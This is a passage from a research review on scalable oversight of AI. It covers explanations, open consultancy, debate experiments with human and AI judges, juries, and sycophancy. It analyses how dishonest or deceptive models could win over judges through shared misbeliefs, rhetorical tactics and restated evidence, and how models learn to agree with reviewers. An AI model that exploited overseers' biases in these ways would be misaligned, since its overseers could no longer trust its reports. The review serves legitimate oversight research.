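| Student right, AI wrong | 35.7% | 21.3% | −0.7 |
| Student wrong, AI right | 74.6% | 88.4% | +1.0 |
| Student wrong, AI wrong | 4.9% | 3.6% | −0.3 |

Explanations had their largest effects, both good and bad, when the AI contradicted the student. When both were wrong, students gave the correct diagnosis hardly any probability even without an explanation (only 6.1% before they saw any advice), so an explanation could do little further harm. Explanations did the most harm when the student was right at first and the AI was wrong, but even then the AI's answer did more. These students gave the correct diagnosis an average probability of 79.9% before they saw the advice. The answer alone lowered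 this to 35.7%, and adding an explanation lowered it by another 14 percentage points.

Confirming explanations may still do harm. Khanna and colleagues also measured confidence by how far students concentrated their points on one diagnosis, on a scale from 0.2 (spread evenly) to 1 (certain). Explanations raised it from 0.89 to 0.92 when the AI was right and from 0.84 to 0.89 when it was wrong. A student who is surer of a wrong diagnosis may be less likely to order another test. However, the published confidence figures don't separate students whose diagnosis the AI confirmed from those whose diagnosis it contradicted. The "both wrong" row also includes cases where the student and the AI chose different wrong diagnoses, which are not false confirmation.

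The experiment varied whether students saw reasons, but whether the AI's advice fit a student's belief depended on the diagnosis, not the reasons. A student who suspects appendicitis because of the pain's location might respond differently to an AI that cites the location than to one that cites a blood test, even if both diagnose appendicitis.

### Crossing fit with correctness

Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest that people may more readily accept explanations that match their beliefs, partly because language models tend to agree with their users. They don't test this, and few studies do so directly. A direct test would keep each AI answer fixed, vary whether the reasons given for it fit what the reviewer already believes, and include both right and wrong answers.

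Suppose that engineers review an AI's diagnoses of stopped trucks. Before each diagnosis, the experimenter tells a random half of them about a voltage drop and the other half about a delayed message. Both clues point to module A. Each engineer writes down a suspected cause, a reason and a probability. The AI then names module A and cites the voltage drop. Everyone reads the same explanation, but it matches the reasoning of only half of them. In some trucks the fault is in module A, and in others both clues are misleading.

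Because chance decides whose reasoning the explanation matches, neither expertise nor the quality of the writing can account for a difference between the groups. In half of the trials the AI should cite the delayed message instead, in case one clue is simply more convincing. The explanations for wrong answers also need a flaw that a careful reader could find, such as a log entry from before the truck's last repair. Otherwise nobody could do better by reading closely, and the experiment would be unable to detect a loss of scrutiny. The result of interest is

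effect of fit = discrimination with matching reasons − discrimination with other reasons

A negative number would mean that engineers are worse at telling right diagnoses from wrong ones when the reasons match their own. Other groups could see the AI's answer without reasons, or answer twice without any AI.

This design would also help separate biased reading from sensible inference. An engineer who reasons well should often find an explanation that differs from her own more convincing, because it gives her a second piece of evidence for module A, while a matching one repeats what she already knows. Telling all the engineers how accurate the AI is would limit what they infer about the AI from a match. If they still accepted more wrong diagnoses when the reasons matched, biased reading would be the more likely cause.

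The experiment would need roughly 800 judgements in each of the four combinations of fit and correctness to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference in discrimination, and more if each engineer's judgements resemble one another. That is about eight times as many as Palod and colleagues had for each kind of answer in each group. Studies without explanations have been far larger. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), 377 people stated their beliefs before and after AI recommendations a total of more than 60,000 times. When a recommendation confirmed what someone was already nearly certain of, their belief hardly moved. The clues given to the engineers should therefore leave them only moderately sure of module A, so that a matching explanation can still shift their belief.

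## Overseers checking the answer of one AI

In everyday use, an overseer usually reads one model's answer and decides whether to accept it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that this is a form of consultancy. It is usually open consultancy, in which the model argues for the answer it prefers. People can do well in open consultancy by deferring to the model, so experimenters often assign the answer it must argue for. But then the overseer no longer has good reason to think that the model is usually right, and that belief may be what stops real overseers from checking.

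In *Open consultancy*, Roger (2024) argued that researchers should compare other oversight methods with open consultancy. In Roger's version, developers train the AI to choose whichever answer and justification a judge will find most convincing. If true answers are easier to argue for than false ones, even an AI that wants to deceive will score best by telling the truth. However, the judge has to rate each argument as if the AI had been assigned its side at random. A judge who trusts a good model and gives full marks to whatever it chooses can be accurate, but the model learns nothing from those marks.

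Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested open consultancy without the training, using language models as judges. The consultant chose the right answer on 71% to 88% of questions, depending on the type of task. It convinced the judges about equally often whether it was right or wrong, so the judges could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. They were also less likely to reject a wrong answer when the consultant had chosen it than when the researchers had assigned it. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the questions a consultant gets wrong are harder than average. If so, experiments with assigned answers underestimate how often overseers miss a model's real mistakes.

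### An early success and a simpler explanation

An earlier experiment with people had been more encouraging. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) let participants chat freely with an AI assistant while they answered four-option questions. Some questions came from specialised exams. Others were about a 5,000-word story, which participants didn't have time to read in the five minutes allowed.

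| Correct answers | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57% | 59% |
| Model alone, best method tried | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |

The results come from only four people per task, because the researchers excluded a fifth person from each who did far better than the others without help. The researchers also revealed the correct answer after every question, which nobody could do for a real overseer. Bowman and colleagues acknowledge these limits and report that participants sometimes accepted false claims because the claims sounded confident and plausible.

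Recchia and colleagues went back to the transcripts and found that participants had sent the model an average of 4.5 messages on exam questions they got right and 5.6 on those they got wrong. Participants were most accurate when they sent none. A replication with a stronger model showed the same pattern. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people may have answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest.

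A rough calculation shows that this could be enough. Suppose people know the answers to a share k of the exam questions and guess among four options on the others. To score 57.2% alone, they need k + (1 − k)/4 = 0.572, which gives k ≈ 0.43. If they accept the model's answer on the remaining 57% of questions, and it is right on 57.2% of those, they score

0.43 + 0.57 × 0.572 ≈ 0.76

The real figure was 75.4%. The close match is partly luck, because the model may do worse on questions whose answers people don't know, and good prompting can make it do better. But people and the model together could have scored higher than either alone without anyone noticing a flaw in the model's reasoning. This advantage shrinks as models improve, and once a model can correctly answer every question its overseer can, the strategy is only as accurate as the model alone.

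The message counts are weaker evidence because people would probably spend longer on hard questions, and get more of them wrong, however they used the model. On the story questions, Recchia and colleagues found no link between the number of messages and accuracy. Participants often asked the model for a quotation and then looked for it in the story. Checking quotations this way may explain the gain on those questions, but it requires a trustworthy text.

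### Four hard questions and a chatbot

Recchia and colleagues chose questions for their first experiment, which they treat as preliminary, on which laypeople do little better than chance. Each of 192 online participants answered four two-option questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. The researchers had asked GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, the same questions directly, and it had answered exactly three of each participant's four correctly. Participants knew only that the model was right most of the time. They gave a probability that each option was correct, asked the model whatever they liked, and then gave a final probability.

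Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, still significantly below the model's 75%. They moved towards the model's original answer by an average of 1.51 in log-odds when it was right and 0.80 when it was wrong. Someone who initially gave that answer a 50% probability would end at 82% in the first case and 69% in the second.

In the 192 cases where the model's answer was wrong, participants ended up right 72 times, so they accepted up to 62% of its wrong answers. The overall accuracy implies that they accepted about 82% of its right ones. The gap between these rates is about 20 points, compared with about 10 if participants had kept their first guesses (assuming these were equally good on both kinds of question). The conversations therefore seem to have helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, but not enough to make them more accurate than if they had always accepted the model's answer.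 Participants overruled the model roughly 175 times, and it had been right in about 100 of those cases. When right answers are three times as common as wrong ones, overruling improves accuracy only if overseers reject wrong answers at more than three times the rate of right ones, and these participants rejected them at about twice the rate.

Some of the 72 successes had little to do with catching errors. In 20 of them, the model switched to the right answer during the conversation and argued for it, so participants only had to believe it. In 40 others, participants drew out contradictions or pieced together the answer from several replies. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions wouldn't work on a model that is consistently wrong or good at lying.

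Half of the participants had also read a model-written argument for each option before the conversation. They moved less towards the model's answer (1.07, against 1.60 for the others) and were more accurate when it was wrong. Their overall accuracy was 73%, against 69% for the others, but this difference could be due to chance. Since Recchia and colleagues saw no matching loss on questions the model got right, a four-point difference overall would mean a difference of about 16 points on the questions it got wrong. Participants who read both arguments nevertheless gave less accurate final probabilities on average, because they doubted the model more and it was usually right.

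Much of the movement towards the model's answer was reasonable. Someone who has no idea of the answer but knows the model is right 75% of the time should raise the probability they give the model's answer from 50% to 75%, a shift of 1.10. Participants shifted more than that when the model was right and less when it was wrong. They ended up somewhat too trusting, typically giving the model's answer a probability of about 81%, but the shift towards wrong answers is not in itself a sign of bias.

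### Twenty minutes of research

In the main experiment, 106 freelancers each worked through 48 questions over several weeks, on the same legal subjects, surgery and Lojban. For each question, they gave a probability, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and gave a second probability. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes without using AI, recording their screens, and gave a third probability. GPT-4 was right on 36 of the 48 questions, and participants again knew only that it was usually right.

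One question was which of two Lojban sentences better translates "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry." GPT-4 chose the sentence with *klaku*, explaining that *krixa*, the word used in the other sentence, means "scream". Participants could look up both words in an online dictionary.

After their research, participants were on average more confident in GPT-4's answer than before, even when it was wrong. This was also true of the second wave of participants, who earned an extra $15 for almost every question they got right. Participants' confidence rose less when the answer was wrong than when it was right, so the research had some value. On average across all the questions, the research roughly doubled the odds that participants gave to the correct answer. But those odds would also have risen on average if participants had simply become surer of all of GPT-4's answers, since three out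 of four were right.

Half of the participants also received six research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. They got 73% right, compared with 74% for those without this guidance. The guidance did not affect how far people moved towards wrong answers, but it made them move less towards right ones. This was partly because the guidance was poor. For the 12 questions that GPT-4 had got wrong, experts thought only 39% of its suggestions were likely to lead a layperson in a useful direction. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test with human judges and a leading model in which any oversight method had beaten open consultancy.

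Ten other people researched the same questions without seeing any AI answer. They also got 73% right, but their scores varied much more. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers, while two others scored 50% and 58%. Among people who saw GPT-4's answers without the guidance, the standard deviation was four percentage points. It would have been about six by chance if each person had an independent 74% chance of getting each question right. The people in this group were therefore probably giving much the same answers as one another, most likely GPT-4's. The comparison is only weak evidence that seeing the AI's answer holds back good researchers and helps poor ones, because the ten were a small, separately recruited group.

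### Finding nothing wrong

Participants often said they had become more confident because they had found nothing to contradict the AI. One participant who was wrong wrote, "I saw no reasoning that pointed to Option B being the correct answer."

Finding nothing is some evidence that an answer is right, but how much depends on how often the research would expose a wrong one. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* likewise bases its guarantees partly on how often a check lets a false claim through. Call the chance of exposing a wrong answer c, and suppose that research never casts doubt on a right answer. For an AI that is right 75% of the time,

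P(AI right | nothing found) = 0.75 / (0.75 + 0.25 × (1 − c))

If an overseer is 75% confident in an AI's answer, and their check would catch 40% of wrong answers and never flag a correct one, finding nothing should raise their confidence to 83%. If the check would catch only 10% of wrong answers, their confidence should rise to just 77%. So even a perfectly rational overseer will sometimes become more confident in a wrong answer.

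Her *average* confidence in wrong answers should still fall. With c at 40%, she exposes four wrong answers in ten, and her confidence in those drops to zero. Her confidence in the other six rises to 83%, so her average is 50%. The average falls for any c above zero, as long as she knows c. The participants' average rose instead, and trust in a usually reliable source can't fully explain that. They must have either overestimated what their research could reveal or read too much support into what they found. But the evidence comes from only 12 wrong answers, so a few unusual questions could have had a large effect.

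The search results may also have been misleading. *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023) found a similar rise without any AI. In one experiment, about 1,000 Americans judged a recent false or misleading news article, then judged it again after the researchers encouraged them to search online. The share who thought it was true rose by seven percentage points. Of those who had correctly called it false, 17.6% switched to calling it true, while only 5.8% of those who had believed it switched the other way. Confirmation bias can't easily explain why people gave up a correct belief. In another experiment, the effect was concentrated among people whose search engines returned low-quality information.

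Searching doesn't always have this effect. *Can “Googling” correct misbelief?* found that it reduced false beliefs. False news is also a special case, because unreliable sites copy one another's stories. Surgery and contract law probably attract fewer hoaxes, but someone looking up a point of law could easily find the general rule and miss the exception that decides the case. GPT-4 learned from similar texts, so it may have made some of its mistakes in the same way.

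People's prior beliefs can also shape their search terms, and search engines then return narrow results that leave those beliefs largely intact. *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (Leung and Urminsky, 2025) reports 21 studies of this pattern. Prompting users to correct for it themselves had little effect. In Recchia and colleagues' experiment, the AI's answer could have supplied the search terms. A participant who looked up the legal rule GPT-4 cited would find that it exists, and might never come across the rule that actually applies.

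### Separating the explanations

Recchia and colleagues call the rise in confidence confirmation bias, referring to the belief that the model is likely to be correct. Because that belief is about the system rather than the question, the result is at least as close to automation bias. Most participants had little idea of the answer before they read GPT-4's. The researchers recorded participants' first guesses but don't report whether people accepted more wrong answers when GPT-4 agreed with those guesses. The experiments therefore provide no direct evidence about explanations that confirm what an overseer already thinks about the question.

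A larger group researching the same questions without AI would show how much the search results contributed to overseers' mistakes. The 12 questions GPT-4 got wrong matter most for this comparison, but the researchers report only overall accuracy for the existing group of ten. If people who never saw GPT-4's answer usually reached the same wrong answer on those questions, the web probably misled everyone. If they usually answered correctly, seeing GPT-4's answer caused the mistakes.

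The screen recordings could help separate biased searching from biased reading. Researchers could show the pages that each participant visited to new readers who don't know GPT-4's answer. If these readers also favour the wrong option, the error came from the pages or from how the participant chose them. If they find the pages inconclusive, the participant probably read too much into them.

To test the effect of believing in the system, an experiment would have to change that belief while keeping the answers and arguments the same. For example, participants could review the same set of answers mixed into two larger batches, one mostly right and one right only half the time, with accurate information about each batch. *Characterizing the Influence of Confirmation Bias on Web Search Behavior* is a useful precedent because it compared people with a positive or negative prior belief with a neutral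 group. Beliefs changed little in any group, but among participants with low information literacy, those with a negative prior belief looked at pages that contradicted it less often than the neutral group did.

### When the overseer can guess the answer

It is easy to hide the model's answer to a question about Lojban until the overseer has done her own research, but for other questions she may already know what the model would say. Recchia and colleagues call this an implicit consultancy effect, in which knowing or guessing a model's claim influences evaluators before any oversight method begins. Their example is an evaluator who must decide whether a powerful model is telling the truth when it claims to share human goals. She hardly needs to ask what it claims, and she may be inclined to believe it because it has been right about so much else or because her employer hopes for a good result.

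Trust is harder to justify here than in the experiments. GPT-4's record on law and surgery questions was a fair guide to its next answer on those subjects, but such a record would be weak evidence of whether a model is honest about its own aims, because a deceptive model could have an equally good one.

Nobody in either experiment had to guess the model's answer, so the implicit effect is still a hypothesis. Recchia and colleagues suggest that future studies imitate this effect by showing judges the model's answer before the oversight method begins. A more direct test would withhold the answer and vary only how easily judges could guess it.

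## Debates before judges who already lean one way

In a debate, an overseer who can guess what a model will say at least hears another model argue against it. Irving and colleagues' 2018 proposal depends on the assumption that it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie. Each debater gains by exposing flaws in the other's case, so the honest side should usually win, and a model rewarded for winning should learn to be honest. But exposing a flaw helps only if the judge recognises it. In 2019, Irving and Askell called on social scientists to test how well people judge such arguments.

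A judge who already leans towards one answer reads a confirming explanation in every debate, along with an argument against it. Suppose the engineer is 80% sure that the fault is in module A, which makes her odds 4 to 1, but it is really in module B. One AI argues for A, with evidence that should double those odds. The other argues for B, with evidence that should cut them to a tenth. If she weighs both fairly,

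odds of A after the debate = 4 × 2 ÷ 10 = 0.8

She now thinks B is slightly more likely, so the honest debater wins. Had she started 95% sure of A (19 to 1), the same debate would have left her at 3.8 to 1 in favour of A, and the honest debater would have lost even though she weighed the evidence perfectly.

Biased reading makes this worse. On most issues, Edwards and Smith's participants rated unwelcome arguments about half as strong as welcome ones. If the engineer gives the argument for B half its proper weight in log-odds, that argument divides the odds of A by only √10, about 3.2. Even starting at 80% confidence in A, she would still favour A by 2.5 to 1.

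One engineer's mistake would do little harm if other judges made different ones. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* treats a human judge's answers as partly random, and notes that a procedure can average out the random noise by sampling enough answers. Errors that judges share don't average out, so the procedure itself has to withstand them. If most judges wrongly lean towards A, a model that can choose its answer and is rewarded for winning will learn to argue for A. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, propose measuring a debate design by the accuracy of its most persuasive answer, which in this case is wrong.

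Debates can also fail for reasons other than shared beliefs. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) cites early human studies at OpenAI in which malicious debaters could win by using ambiguous language.

### Claims about COVID-19

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested debate on people with firm views about COVID-19. They selected 68 judges from a pool of 650. Half the judges held mainstream views and half were sceptical of the scientific consensus. The judges decided whether claims were true, for example that homemade cloth masks block fewer germs than surgical ones. They gave an answer and a confidence rating, went through three rounds of argument from GPT-4o, and then answered again. They could question the model during these rounds. Two copies of the model argued in debate sessions, and one copy argued for an assigned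 answer in consultancy sessions.

Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% over 448 debate sessions, and slipped from 61.4% to 60.0% over 448 consultancy sessions.

Rahman and colleagues report separately the consultancy sessions where the consultant argued for the judge's first answer, so these sessions also show how judges treat an AI that agrees with them. The acceptance rates in the table are calculated from their figures.

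| | Right consultant accepted | Wrong consultant accepted | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultant argues for the judge's first answer | 121 of 135 (89.6%) | 73 of 90 (81.1%) | 8.5 points |
| Consultant argues against it | 62 of 83 (74.7%) | 71 of 140 (50.7%) | 24.0 points |

Judges were much worse at telling right consultants from wrong ones when the consultant agreed with them. Judges with mainstream views accepted 91% of the consultants who agreed with them, both when the consultant was right (62 of 68) and when the consultant was wrong (39 of 43).

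We would expect this pattern if people don't scrutinise confirming explanations, but we would also expect it if judges simply tended to keep their first answer. If every judge had done so, both acceptance rates in the top row would be 100% and discrimination would be zero. Judges changed their answer in only 31 of the 225 sessions in that row, compared with 133 of 223 in the bottom row, and the two rates can't differ by much when few judges change their answer.

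Comparing odds partly allows for this. The odds of changing a wrong answer were 2.0 times the odds of changing a right one when the consultant agreed with the judge, and 2.9 times when the consultant disagreed. The difference between these ratios could easily be chance. The 15.5-point gap in discrimination is also only borderline statistically significant, and that calculation treats every session as independent, although each judge took part in several. Nobody in the experiment answered twice without hearing an argument, so we can't tell how many of the 73 shared errors judges would have repeated anyway.

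Overall, consultancy did not make judges better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Before hearing any argument, judges already agreed with 62% of the right consultants and 39% of the wrong ones, a difference of 23 points. Afterwards they accepted 84% and 63%, a difference of 21. If we treat one debater's answer as the output under review, judges would have accepted 63% of right answers and 37% of wrong ones before the debate, and 70% and 30% after it, so the difference rose from 26 points to 40.

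### Which judges debate helped

One might expect debate to help mainly by correcting mistaken judges. Rahman and colleagues' percentages make it possible to check.

| | After debate | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Right first answers that judges abandoned | 43 of 283 (15%) | 85 of 275 (31%) |
| Wrong first answers that judges corrected | 74 of 165 (45%) | 79 of 173 (46%) |

Debate's advantage over consultancy came from judges who were right to begin with, and whom a consultant arguing for the wrong answer might have persuaded to change their minds. Debate did not correct a larger share of mistakes than consultancy did.

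The 46% for consultancy averages two very different situations, though. Judges corrected 19% of their errors when the consultant argued for the same wrong answer and 75% when the consultant argued for the right one. Debate therefore helps judges more than consultancy when the consultant would have shared their mistake, but less when the consultant would have been right. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), which established consultancy as a comparison for debate, likewise attributes many judging errors in consultancies to evidence that judges missed because they heard only one side.

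Which method is more accurate depends on how often the adviser is right. If that probability is q, and judges accept 84% of right answers and reject 37% of wrong ones, then

accuracy with a consultant = 0.84q + 0.37(1 − q)

Open consultancy's accuracy overtakes debate's 70.1% once q, the share of questions on which the consultant chooses the right answer, passes about 0.70. In Kenton and colleagues' experiments, consultants that chose their own answer were right more often than this. Open consultancy might therefore have matched or beaten debate on accuracy here, though judges would still have accepted about twice as many of the wrong answers. *When does debate help a weak judge?* similarly observes that earlier results favoured debate especially when the consultant had to argue for the wrong answer half the time, and when debaters could present evidence that the judge lacked.

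Firm beliefs were harder to correct. After a debate, judges corrected 61.5% of the errors they had held with low confidence but only 33.3% of those they had held with high confidence. After consultancy, they corrected 41.9% of the high-confidence errors, although the difference from debate may be due to chance.

Before the debates, the judges' general attitude to COVID-19 made little difference to their accuracy. Sceptics judged 62.0% of the claims correctly, and people with mainstream views 64.2%. So the judges made many individual mistakes, but there was little sign of a false belief that a whole group shared. Debate's advantage over consultancy was 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 points for sceptics, but this difference between the groups was not statistically significant.

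### Judges who start from a false belief

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, chose ten scientific topics on which many people start out wrong. For the topic of supersonic aircraft, participants first said whether anyone had built aircraft that can reliably fly faster than sound. They then chose between two specific statements: that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and that it funded research into them and lost interest. After reading a three-round debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, they chose again. The five experiments had 507 participants in total, each of whom saw only one debate or consultancy.

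The debaters had to argue from the general belief that matched their statement, so the one defending the false account of US policy also claimed that nobody had built a working supersonic airliner. For a participant who already thought so, this explanation was fully confirming, because both its reasons and its conclusion matched her beliefs. The experiment didn't test the same conclusion with different reasons, so it can't show how much it mattered that the reasons matched participants' beliefs.

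| Method and general belief at the start | People | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate, true belief | 47 | 61.7% | 70.2% |
| Debate, false belief | 45 | 20.0% | 44.4% |
| Debate, everyone | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Consultancy, true belief | 48 | 60.4% | 58.3% |
| Consultancy, false belief | 32 | 37.5% | 34.4% |
| Consultancy, everyone | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% |

The overall gain from debate is statistically significant, but neither group's gain is significant on its own. Consultancy didn't improve accuracy, yet it raised average confidence more than debate did (from 57 to 73 out of 100, compared with 58 to 68 for debate).

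No group answered twice without reading an argument, and this causes a different problem here. When most first answers are wrong, random changes of mind raise accuracy. Of the 45 people with a false belief who read a debate, 15 changed their answer. Random switching would be expected to correct 12 errors and replace three right answers with wrong ones, a gain of 20 percentage points. In fact, 13 people corrected an error and two abandoned a right answer, a gain of 24 points. The largest improvement in the table is therefore hard to distinguish from random switching.

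Among all 92 people, random switching would explain only about four of the 16 points. It can't explain the gain from debate in the COVID-19 experiment, because most first answers there were right, so switching at random would have lowered accuracy.

Most people with a false belief still chose the false statement after the debate, which matters more for debate's basic assumption. If a developer used such verdicts to train models, the honest debater would win about 70% of the time before judges with the true belief and 44% before judges with the false one. It would win more than half overall only if fewer than about 78% of the judges held the false belief. The 44% comes from only 45 people, so the real figure could be above half. But if it is not, training on a question that nearly everyone gets wrong would reward the dishonest debater more often than the honest one.

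Another 89 people read a debate about one statement and then answered a question about a different statement on the same topic. They answered this new question correctly 58.4% of the time, compared with 50.6% for the first question before the debate. Carro and colleagues suggest that the benefit carried over to the new question, but 58.4% is not significantly better than guessing.

### AI judges with instructed beliefs

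Developers may want AI models to do much of the judging, since people are slow and expensive. Carro and colleagues also tested AI judges, writing a true or false general belief into their instructions. The table shows how often five commercial models chose the true statement before and after a debate.

| Judge | True belief: before → after | False belief: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 91% → 93% | 13% → 8% |
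| GPT-5.2 | 86% → 99% | 17% → 6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 99% → 100% | 6% → 8% |
| GPT-4o | 90% → 95% | 18% → 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% → 100% | 4% → 20% |

As judges, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2 moved further towards whichever belief their instructions contained, although Claude's changes in this test were small enough to be chance. The pattern was clearer among Claude judges who were about to discuss the debate in panels of three. After they read the debate, accuracy rose from 91.2% to 97.1% among those given a true belief and fell from 10.9% to 3.9% among those given a false one. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, however, became more accurate with either belief.

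The effect of a false belief also varied among three small open models. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell from 45% to 14%, while Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B improved slightly. All three became less accurate when their belief was true. They also tended to favour whichever argument came first.

The results for Claude and GPT-5.2 look like biased assimilation, but judges that were only playing a role would produce them too. The judges had instructions to answer from an assigned perspective and to revise it if the debate gave them strong enough reasons. Before the debate, a judge may not have realised which statement fitted its assigned belief. The debaters then explained the connection, which would have helped it play its role. However, argument could still move the Claude judges away from their assigned beliefs. With a single consultant, who was right half the time, their accuracy fell from 92% to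 75% when the belief was true and rose from 11% to 21% when it was false.

Rahman and colleagues used a gentler method, giving GPT-4o judges the demographic details and COVID-19 opinions of their human participants. These judges were right 78.5% of the time when the debaters knew whom they were addressing and 77.3% when they didn't. Human judges were right 70.1% of the time, and GPT-4o without a persona was right 69.8% of the time. So it matters how experimenters give an AI judge its beliefs, and it's unclear which method, if either, produces something like a person's prior belief.

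### Adding more judges

If three judges are each right with probability p, independently of one another, their majority vote is right with probability 3p² − 2p³. Voting therefore improves accuracy when each judge is right more than half the time (from 70% to 78%, for example) but reduces it when each is right less than half the time (from 44% to 41%).

Carro and colleagues put participants who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three and counted their votes, though the groups never met. After the debates, about 70% of the people with a true general belief and 44% of those with a false one had the right answer. Groups in which most members held the true belief voted correctly 83% of the time, and groups in which most held the false belief did so 42% of the time, roughly as the formula predicts.

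Across all groups, majority votes went from 43.1% correct before the debate to 62.5% after it. Votes weighted by confidence went from 45.8% to 65.3%, the best result for human judges in the study. Most of this improvement comes from the debates, since about 59% of individual answers were correct after the debate even before they were combined by voting. The two voting rules differ by only two groups out of 72. When people instead discussed the debate with one another, they became more confident but no more accurate.

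Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem*, include biased judgement among five bottlenecks in human supervision of AI. In another paper from 2026, according to Carro and colleagues, Voudouris, Witte and Akata show that systematic errors by judges could let dishonest debaters win, and argue that juries could reduce this risk if the jurors are diverse. They also think it crucial to consider the worst case. A dishonest debater who could choose what to claim might steer the argument towards a point that most jurors get wrong. Carro and colleagues' debaters argued for assigned statements, so their experiments can't show how well a jury would withstand this.

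AI juries illustrate why diversity among judges matters. When two of three Claude Sonnet 4 judges had a false belief in their instructions, the panel's majority vote was right 12% of the time both before and after the debate. Across all panels, using seven judges instead of three made no significant difference. Discussion significantly improved accuracy only in panels of seven that mixed models and personas, where it rose from 58.3% to 64.3%. The experiment can't separate the effect of the models from that of the personas.

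Using different models as jurors may not make their errors independent. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) estimates how strongly AI jurors' errors are correlated when all the jurors are copies of one model. The correlation was 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for the stronger MiniMax models on one test. At a correlation of 1, extra jurors would add nothing. Juries that mixed model families under the same prompt also did worse than they would have with independent errors.

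### Debaters who use rhetorical tricks

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested whether debaters could win by exploiting judges' biases. In each debate, two AI models argued over which suspect was guilty in one of four detective stories. In most versions, one model used one of four tactics: repeating a favourable first impression (anchoring), padding its argument, using logical fallacies, or using jargon. Each of 369 participants read one debate and named the culprit.

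The tactics shifted verdicts by an average of 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). A side that would otherwise win half its debates would win about 59% when it used a tactic. The estimates for individual tactics ranged from 7 to 11 points, but none was statistically significant on its own. Typical rhetoric may have a smaller effect, because the researchers kept a manipulated debate only if the tactic swung the verdict of at least one of six AI models towards the side using it and swung none the other way.

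The 88 participants who correctly identified which side had used a tactic were less likely to decide in that side's favor (48%, against 63% of the others). Noticing a tactic may protect people from it. But participants answered the question about tactics after giving their verdict, and people may be more likely to notice tactics in an argument they have already rejected.

Liu and colleagues left out confirmation bias, which they considered difficult to manipulate through text alone. A debater can't deliberately fit an argument to a judge's beliefs without some idea of what the judge believes, and these participants had not read the stories before. Experimenters could instead plant a belief with a randomly chosen clue, as in the proposed test with engineers, and compare how often the honest side won when the clue was misleading and when it wasn't.

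Judges in this experiment were right 63% of the time when the honest side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues interpret this as an effect of speaking order, which would be a serious problem for debate. But the order was fixed within each story, with the honest side first in two stories and second in the other two, so the same gap would appear if the second pair of stories was harder. The dishonest side always accused the innocent suspect whom earlier readers had been most inclined to blame, so judges may have leaned more strongly towards the wrong answer in some stories than in others.

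### How much to expect from debate

The hopeful reading relies on comparing debate with consultancy, in which the judge hears from a single adviser. In both experiments that asked people for an answer before and after, debate improved accuracy and consultancy did not. On COVID-19 questions, judges corrected 45% of their errors after hearing a debate, but 19% after hearing from an adviser who shared the error. Recchia and colleagues' participants were also better at resisting a model's wrong answers if they had first read an argument for each option. Better debaters and longer debates might help further. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), for example, found that extra rounds helped most when the AI judge was weak.

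The sceptical reading is compatible with all of this, because it concerns mistaken beliefs that most judges share. Most people with a false general belief still chose the false statement after a debate, and voting entrenched such errors in groups where most members held the belief. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate may help most when it gives judges information they lack, and less when it has to overturn a belief they already hold.

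*Automated alignment is harder than you think* adds that debate may fail on hard, loosely defined tasks because it has no good way to combine correlated evidence. This could happen to the engineer. Suppose her odds for module A are 6 to 1, mainly because of a log entry, and the AI arguing for A cites the same entry. She should count it only once, which leaves the odds at 6 ÷ 10 = 0.6, and side with the AI arguing for B. If she treats the entry as new evidence and doubles the odds, she gets 6 × 2 ÷ 10 = 1.2 and sides with the AI arguing for A. That AI can cause this error without saying anything false, just by restating evidence she already found convincing.

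The evidence that debate protects people from a single misleading AI is fairly good. There is little evidence that it can correct an error most judges share, because neither human experiment deliberately assembled judges who nearly all held the same false belief. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) also cites a 2025 study in which debate did best of four oversight games, but all four succeeded less often as the overseen system grew stronger. The debaters in the two human experiments were not trained on their judges' verdicts. A model trained with thousands of such verdicts as rewards could learn which mistakes its judges share.

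## How models adapt to what the reviewer already believes

Developers train most chatbots on people's approval, which leads the chatbots to produce more of whatever raters like. That may include agreement with what the raters already believe.

A model could learn to match a reviewer's beliefs by imitating human writing, in which replies tend to fit what the other person has just said. It could also learn to do this if training gave higher scores to answers that agreed. Or it could match a particular reviewer's beliefs because somebody told it to win her over and agreeing with her was an effective way to do it.

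The text of an answer may not reveal which of these happened. *Gotta Catch them all* (Jain, Yost and Abdullah, 2026) divided sycophancy differently, into three hypothesised modes, and compared them across 948 situations in which a model was under social pressure. A classifier given only the text identified the mode 57.8% of the time, although the modes were clearly distinct in the model's internal activity.

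### From approval to agreement

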